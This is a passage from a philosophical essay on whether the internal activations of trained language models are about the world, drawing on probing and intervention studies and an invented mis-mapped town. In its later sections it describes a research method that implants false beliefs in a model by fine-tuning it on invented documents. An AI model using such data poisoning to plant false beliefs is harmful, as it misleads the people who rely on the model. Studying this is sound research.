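In the last case, a real pupil named Rossi edited the letters, and the model learned about him from several books but got his name wrong. A reader who checked would probably say that the model had misnamed the editor, which implies that the sentence was about Rossi. A theory based only on the history of the name "Valdini" can't explain this. Evans's early theory can, because it ties a name's reference to the main source of the information associated with the name. So can a theory that requires a reliable link. But the sentence reads the same whether the model misnamed Rossi or made up a pupil, and the only way to tell is to investigate how the model produced it.

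## Whether a trained network's internal states are about the world

Researchers can investigate how a network produced a sentence about Peano's pupil, because they can record every number the network computes along the way.

A language model turns each word or fragment of a word into a list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list through a series of layers that each change the numbers. Llama-2-7B, a fairly small model that Meta released in 2023, has 4,096 activations for each word or fragment at each layer. Training shaped these activations by adjusting the network until it predicted text well, and nobody decided what any of them should stand for.

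Researchers train a probe to look for a quantity in a network's activations. For latitude, they run thousands of place names through the network, record the activations, and find the weighted sum of them that comes closest to the places' true latitudes. They then test the same weights on places they had left out. If the estimates are accurate, latitude is decodable. The network is not given the latitudes the researchers used, so this shows only that someone can work them out from its activations. To test whether the network uses those activations, researchers perform an intervention, in which they alter some activations partway through the computation and observe the effect on the output.

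### A board game without a board

The best-known experiment of this kind uses Othello, in which two players put black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million randomly generated games, each recorded only as a list of the squares on which players had moved. The network wasn't given the board, the colours or the rules, yet on new games its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. It can't have memorized the games, because when Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate was still only 0.02%.

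They then trained probes to read each square as empty, black or white. The best probe, itself a small network, misclassified about 1.7% of squares, whereas the same kind of probe on an untrained network misclassified about 26%. The error rate of linear probes, which use only weighted sums, never fell below 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the linear probes did poorly because Othello-GPT encodes a disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, rather than as black or white. A linear probe can easily read "mine" or "yours", but not colour, because a black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next.

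Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black, and then let the network finish its prediction. If the network used the board position, it should now predict the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, its list of legal moves contained 0.12 mistakes on average, compared with 2.68 when its original predictions were scored against the altered boards. On 1,000 other boards, which no sequence of legal moves could produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The second result is especially strong because such boards could not have appeared in the network's training data.

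*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) takes these results to show that the network has an internal model of an external state. It compares Othello-GPT to a bird that calls out legal moves and is found to have laid out the whole position in two kinds of seed. The comparison is apt, except that most of the training games had no external board, because a computer generated them and nobody played them. The list of moves also completely determines the position, so the experiment can't show whether the network's internal state is about discs on a table or about what follows from the list. If a clerk had miscopied a move in a championship game, the activations would presumably have matched the clerk's list rather than the actual board.

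### Four findings

When researchers say that a network represents something, they may have any of four findings in mind:

1. The quantity is decodable, so a probe can recover it from the activations.
2. The network uses it, so altering the activations changes the output in the way that a change in the quantity should.
3. The state can be wrong about it.
4. The state is about it, so this quantity, and not another that usually goes with it, settles whether the state is accurate.

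The first finding doesn't imply the second. Even on the untrained Othello network, a probe did better than always guessing "empty", although a network that can't play makes no use of the board. Nor does the second imply the fourth, since a network may use a state because it goes with something else. The third finding depends on the fourth. Researchers can observe that a probe's reading differs from the truth, but this is the network's mistake only if the state was about that quantity to begin with. (It could also be the probe's mistake.)

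The Othello interventions establish the second finding very well. They also provide some evidence for the third, since an altered state leads the network to predict moves that are wrong for the actual game, much as the frog's response to a plastic pellet leads it to snap.

### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether ordinary language models represent where places are. They ran the names of 39,585 places through the Llama-2 models and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the models' internal states. For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the predictions explained 91% of the variation in the true coordinates of places not used to train the probes (an R² of 0.91). Probes also predicted the years in which historical figures died, with an R² of 0.84, but for places within New York City the R²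 was only 0.36.

Gurnee and Tegmark saw that a network might do well on this test without representing where places are. If it stored only which country each place is in, the probe could learn a typical latitude for each country and assign it to every place there. The geography would then be in the probe and not in the network. To check, they trained probes with one country left out. On a scale where random guessing scores 0.5, the average error for the largest model rose from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the network has learned something like position.

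They also found single neurons whose activity tracks a place's location or a work's date. When they fixed one of the date neurons at various values, Llama-2-7B changed its prediction of the decade in which a song, film or book appeared. They tested the location neurons only by switching them off, which shows that these neurons matter to some predictions but not that they work as coordinates.

### How much comes from the company words keep

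In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) reran the test on static word vectors, which are much simpler than a language model. A static word vector is a list of numbers, the same in every sentence, that summarizes which words a given word tends to appear near. Averaging the vectors of the words in a place's name gave an R² between 0.50 and 0.59. Vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which distinguish places that share a name, reached 0.79, while Llama-2-7B scored about 0.89 on the same places. Some of the associated words are easy to interpret. Names of places further east are closer to British spellings such as "organising", and names of southern places are closer to "dengue".

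Llama still did better than the Wikipedia vectors, with half of its readings falling within 758 kilometres of the true location, compared with 2,448 for the vectors. But much of the language model's advantage comes from getting the country right. Someone who knew only each place's country and guessed that country's average position would score 0.96. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every set of readings did worse than guessing the missing continent's average coordinates.

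This is a serious objection to treating decodability as evidence of a map, but it doesn't show that there is no map. After Barenholtz removed everything in Llama's activations that a list of countries could predict, a new probe could still put places within a country in roughly the right order, with a correlation of about 0.55 for latitude. Removing what the word vectors added lowered this only to 0.46. Barenholtz acknowledges that larger models may do better, and doesn't address interventions.

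Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why word statistics contain so much geography. They assume that how often two place names appear together depends only on the distance between the places, and prove that a system that learns from such statistics will arrange words spaced evenly along a scale in smooth waves, from which a linear probe can recover their positions. The names of the months form a ring, and they still do after Karkada and colleagues remove every sentence that mentions two of them, because many other words also vary with the season.

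So the statistics have the structure they do because of the calendar and the globe. A critic who says that a network has "only" learned word patterns may therefore be describing how the network gets its information, not what the information is about. A frog's eye responds to a pattern on the retina, but hardly anyone concludes that the frog represents its own retina.

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, gave 5,075 real cities meaningless code numbers and trained networks on seven kinds of geometrical problem about them, such as the distance between two cities or whether two lines cross. The networks never received coordinates, but a network trained on all seven tasks arranged the cities in a recognizable world map. This is the clearest positive result about places, because the training used no ordinary words, so textual cues such as dengue and British spelling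 can't explain it.

Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and taught the network about them through one task at a time. The network could use the new cities in all the other tasks if it had learned them from angles, but only for distances if it had learned them from distances. Someone who had marked a new city on a map could answer every kind of question about it. The network's map was easy to decode, but whether it worked as a map for the new cities depended on which task was used to teach them.

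### Directions in Manhattan

A network can predict well without having the world right. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show this with a simple game in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. Players drop discs into seven columns, each of which holds 1,000, until all are full. A program that ignores the board and names a column at random will make a legal move more than 99% of the time, because columns are hardly ever full.

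Vafa and colleagues use two tests that examine continuations longer than a single move. In the compression test, two sequences lead to the same situation, and a network with a correct model should allow the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the sequences lead to different situations, and the network should allow continuations after one that it rules out after the other. Vafa and colleagues applied both tests to networks trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys through Manhattan's 4,580 intersections.

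| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds current intersection | Compression | Valid routes with no detours | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 8% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 100% |

(The percentages are rounded. A perfect compression score is 1, and a detour replaces the network's chosen turn with another legal one.)

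On the usual tests, both networks appear to have learned the city's street map. The one trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time, but it could not recover when a detour took it off its route. Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that best fitted the routes of the random-walk network. It had far more streets running in impossible directions and nonexistent flyovers than random errors at the same rate would have produced. In Othello, the network trained on random games passed both tests and the one trained on championship games did badly on both, although the two had scored similarly on the usual tests. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) continues this work by looking for sequences that make a network fail, and likewise warns that probes can suggest that a network has a sound world model when it doesn't.

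A bad map of Manhattan can still be a map of Manhattan, so the imaginary flyovers are evidence that the network's map is inaccurate, not that it fails to represent the city. The compression failures raise more doubt about whether it does. A network that treats the same corner as two different places, depending on the route taken to it, may have no state that stands for the corner, only states that stand for the end of one route or another.

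### A town that the atlases put in the wrong place

Imagine a town called Vardenne, at 47° north. An old atlas misprinted its latitude as 42°, and nearly every later text copied the mistake. Vardenne is also famous for breeding sledge dogs, so the words near its name are mostly typical of places around 60°. Suppose we take a probe that reads latitude well for other towns and apply it to a network's activations for "Vardenne". What does the state it reads represent?

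A network's internal state for a town's name might be about the town's latitude, the latitude that texts report, or a pattern in the words found near the name. These three correspond for most towns, so a probe trained on any one of them would work almost as well for the others. The researchers' choice of label doesn't settle which one the state is about. With its sign reversed, the output of a probe for a town's latitude gives the latitude of the point on the opposite side of the earth, which fits Newman's objection that a match of structure is easy to find.

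The three candidates give different values for Vardenne, but a single reading isn't enough to decide between them. A reading of 60° would favour the word pattern. A reading of 47° would favour the latitude, and this is possible because other texts might give correct distances to neighbouring towns, from which a network like Park's could compute the position. The most likely reading is perhaps 42°, but the state could then be either an accurate record of what texts report or a mistaken record of the latitude.

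We don't have this difficulty with people. A geography teacher who learned from the atlas that Vardenne is at 42° has a false belief about Vardenne, not a true one about atlases. One sign of this is that when she learns of the misprint, she stops believing that the town is at 42° but still believes that the atlases put it there. We can test the network in a similar way by putting a correction in its prompt: "A new survey has found Vardenne at 47°, though every atlas still has 42°." As a control, a second prompt can describe the palm trees in the town's heated greenhouse, which adds words associated with the south without indicating where the town is.

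| If the state is about | First reading | After the correction | After the palm trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| the latitude | 47°, or 42° by mistake | 47° | no change |
| the latitude as texts report it | 42° | 42° | no change |
| a word pattern | about 60° | about 60° | lower |

The correction needs a control, because it also adds the number 47 to the prompt. The control could be "A hoaxer has put Vardenne at 47°, though every survey still has 42°." The two prompts use nearly the same words, but only the correction gives a reason to revise the town's latitude. The prompts should also allow the network to reject a stated latitude, since a network that accepts any number it is given isn't tracking latitude.

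Barenholtz asks for similar tests, using places whose described location differs from what the words around them suggest. Such places would separate the word pattern from the other two candidates, the latitude and the reported latitude. Separating those two from each other would require texts that misreport the latitude, because they match whenever the descriptions are correct.

Researchers could create such an error deliberately instead of waiting for a misprint. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false claims in Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, by training it further on 40,000 invented documents for each claim, mixed with ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes usually bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The same method could teach a network that a real town is five degrees from its true position. If the probe's reading then shifted too, that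 would show that the network's state depends on texts, but the teacher's belief also depends on texts. The informative test would be how the network then responded to evidence of the forgery or to a task in which the town's real position mattered.

The more closely a state tracks the difference between good and bad sources, the less reason there is to say it is about the sources. Someone could still say that after the correction the state is about what the most trustworthy text reports, but a text is trustworthy about Vardenne to the extent that it gets Vardenne right.

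### Information, function, safety and knowledge

By Dretske's original standard, the state carries the information that Vardenne is at 47° only if, given the state, the town is certain to be there. The published readings fall far short of certainty. Half of Llama-2-7B's were off by more than 750 kilometres, almost seven degrees of latitude. The state may carry less precise information, but researchers would have to find a range within which it is never wrong and say which conditions they are holding fixed. One obvious condition is that the texts are right, and under that condition the latitude and the reported latitude can't differ. Dretske would then ask which information the state developed to carry in training, and researchers can't find that out by probing the finished network.

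On a functional account, such as Shea's, the state's content depends on what its connection with latitude helps the network achieve. Gurnee and Tegmark provide some evidence about this. When they switched off one location neuron in Llama-2-7B, the ten passages on which the model's predictions worsened most were all about climate. But in training, the network succeeds by predicting what people wrote. A state at 42° better predicts the words of an author who trusted the atlas and gave Vardenne mild winters, while a state at 47° better predicts a visitor's diary of the snow. To apply the account, we would need to know how much of the network's success comes from predicting each kind of text, and the overall effect of switching off a neuron doesn't show this.

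Openshaw's safety condition is easier to meet for a famous city. If Lisbon had been five degrees further north, people would have written different things about it, and training would have produced different activations. A network can meet the condition despite its mistake about Vardenne if enough of its other states about the town are reliable. Probing studies don't show whether they are, because they test one property across thousands of places, and the condition requires testing many properties of one place. It also requires results from slightly different worlds, which Park's method could supply by moving a city, generating the problems again and retraining. Even then, meeting the condition would show only that the state is about Vardenne. The condition presupposes which property the state attributes to the town, and the three candidates differ on that.

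Knowledge maximization favors one property over the other, but it seems to be the wrong one. Suppose the texts are wrong about the latitudes of ten out of 1,000 towns, and the network's activations follow the texts. The network could know 1,000 things if its states are about what the texts report, but at most 990 if they are about latitudes, so knowledge maximization favors the first interpretation. By the same reasoning, the teacher's beliefs about geography would be about what atlases say.

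A defender can reply that the teacher also has separate beliefs about what atlases say, and that we have to interpret all her states together. Giving both sets of beliefs the same content would make one set redundant. This is a good reply, and it suggests looking for two states in the network, one that changes with the correction and one that stays at 42°. Until researchers find the second, the count favours interpreting the network's states as being about reports.

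### Whether there are any beliefs to count

This counting assumes that the network can know things. If knowledge requires belief and the network has no beliefs, it knows nothing, so the count is zero for every candidate assignment.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling a state inside a language model belief-like. Roughly, the state should be right about the things we would expect the model to get right (accuracy), fit together logically with other such states (coherence), work the same way across subjects (uniformity) and affect what the model does (use). They argue that relying on any one of these alone is risky.

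For latitude, there is some evidence on each of the four standards. The probes' scores bear on accuracy. To test uniformity, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with whole kinds of place left out, then tested them on those kinds. The average error for the largest model rose only from 0.113 to 0.147. The effect of switching off the location neuron is modest evidence of use. Vafa and colleagues' compression test effectively tests coherence, and many networks fail it. GPT-4 solved all the seating puzzles in which the clues fixed the arrangement, but it scored 0.21 for compression, meaning it often gave inconsistent answers about what two equivalent sets of clues allowed. These results come from different networks, most of them now old, and don't show that any single system meets all four standards.

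Slocum and colleagues come closest to testing belief as a whole. They tested whether an implanted claim affected tasks that never mentioned it, such as writing code for a smart oven, whether it survived argument, and whether its internal traces resembled those of claims the model had learned in its original training. Claims implanted through invented documents often did well on all three tests. When the researchers instead told the model in a prompt that cakes bake at 450°F, its answers reflected the claim but abandoned it when challenged, and probes could still distinguish the claim from those learned in the original training. So the model doesn't process all text alike, which is some evidence against the view that its states only record what texts report.

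The method worked less well for claims that conflict with basic science. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticize a passage that stated it. If a student did this, we would hesitate to say that she believed either the inverse cube law or the correct inverse square law.

Using such standards to get knowledge maximization started also raises a problem of order, because we have to know what a state is about before we can tell whether it is accurate. A reading of 42° counts against the accuracy of Vardenne's state if the state is about the latitude, but in favour of it if the state is about the texts. So we can't first establish that the network has accurate beliefs and then ask what content would give it the most knowledge. A maximizer would have to settle both questions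 together, as Davidson and Williamson do for people, by asking which complete interpretation best meets the standards. This isn't viciously circular, but it means the standards can't provide independent evidence about content.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should explain AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, which are attitudes such as belief, desire or degree of confidence towards a proposition. He sets them the challenge of "thought logging", which means recording all of a system's relevant attitudes over time. A probe supplies only a small part of an entry in such a log. It produces the number 42 for Vardenne, but the entry must also record whether the network believes that the town is at 42°, believes that atlases put it there, or is supposing so for the sake of a story. The log therefore needs philosophical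 theories of content as well as probes, and Chalmers examines both for this purpose.

A defender of the channel claim doesn't need such a log, because a reliable link to Vardenne doesn't require beliefs about it.

### Grounding without eyes

Stevan Harnad asked in 1990 how a system's symbols could mean anything if other symbols were all it had to define them. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the same question about lists of numbers in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), they distinguish five things that people have meant by grounding and argue that the central one is referential, a matter of being connected to the things represented. On their view, this connection comes from causes and history, so a system doesn't need senses or a body to have it. The argument goes roughly like this:

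1. A state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and has acquired the function of doing so.
2. People write what they do partly because of how the world is, so a network trained on their texts can have states that carry information about the world.
3. When people then correct the network's answers, they reward it for being right about the world, and this gives some of those states the required function.
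4. So some networks trained only on text have states that are about the world.

The first step relies on a form of teleosemantics. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that some networks can meet the theory's condition in limited domains without human correction. Othello-GPT looks like a good candidate because whether a predicted move is legal depends directly on the board position.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* discusses what this kind of grounding achieves if it isn't evidence that a model understands language. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't take a position on this question. One answer is that grounding would make the model's states capable of being true or false, like the frog's, which is already significant. If the argument works, it also provides a counterexample to the view that all content depends on the thinker's knowledge, since it has no premise about what the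 network knows.

Vardenne raises a harder problem for the third step. The people who correct a model's answers usually look up a town's latitude in an atlas. They find 42°, reward the model for writing 42°, and would mark 47° wrong. Their corrections strengthen a state for agreeing with the atlas. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the correctors want the truth, and use the atlas only because it is generally right. But on a theory of function, a state's function depends on its actual history of success, not on the correctors' aims. For most towns, that history fits the latitude and the atlas's report of it equally well.

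Training could also reward a network for measured results instead of answers that someone looks up. Suppose the network set the angle of solar panels in a thousand towns, and its reward depended on how much electricity they produced. A state at 42° for Vardenne would then reduce its reward, whatever figure appeared in the atlases.
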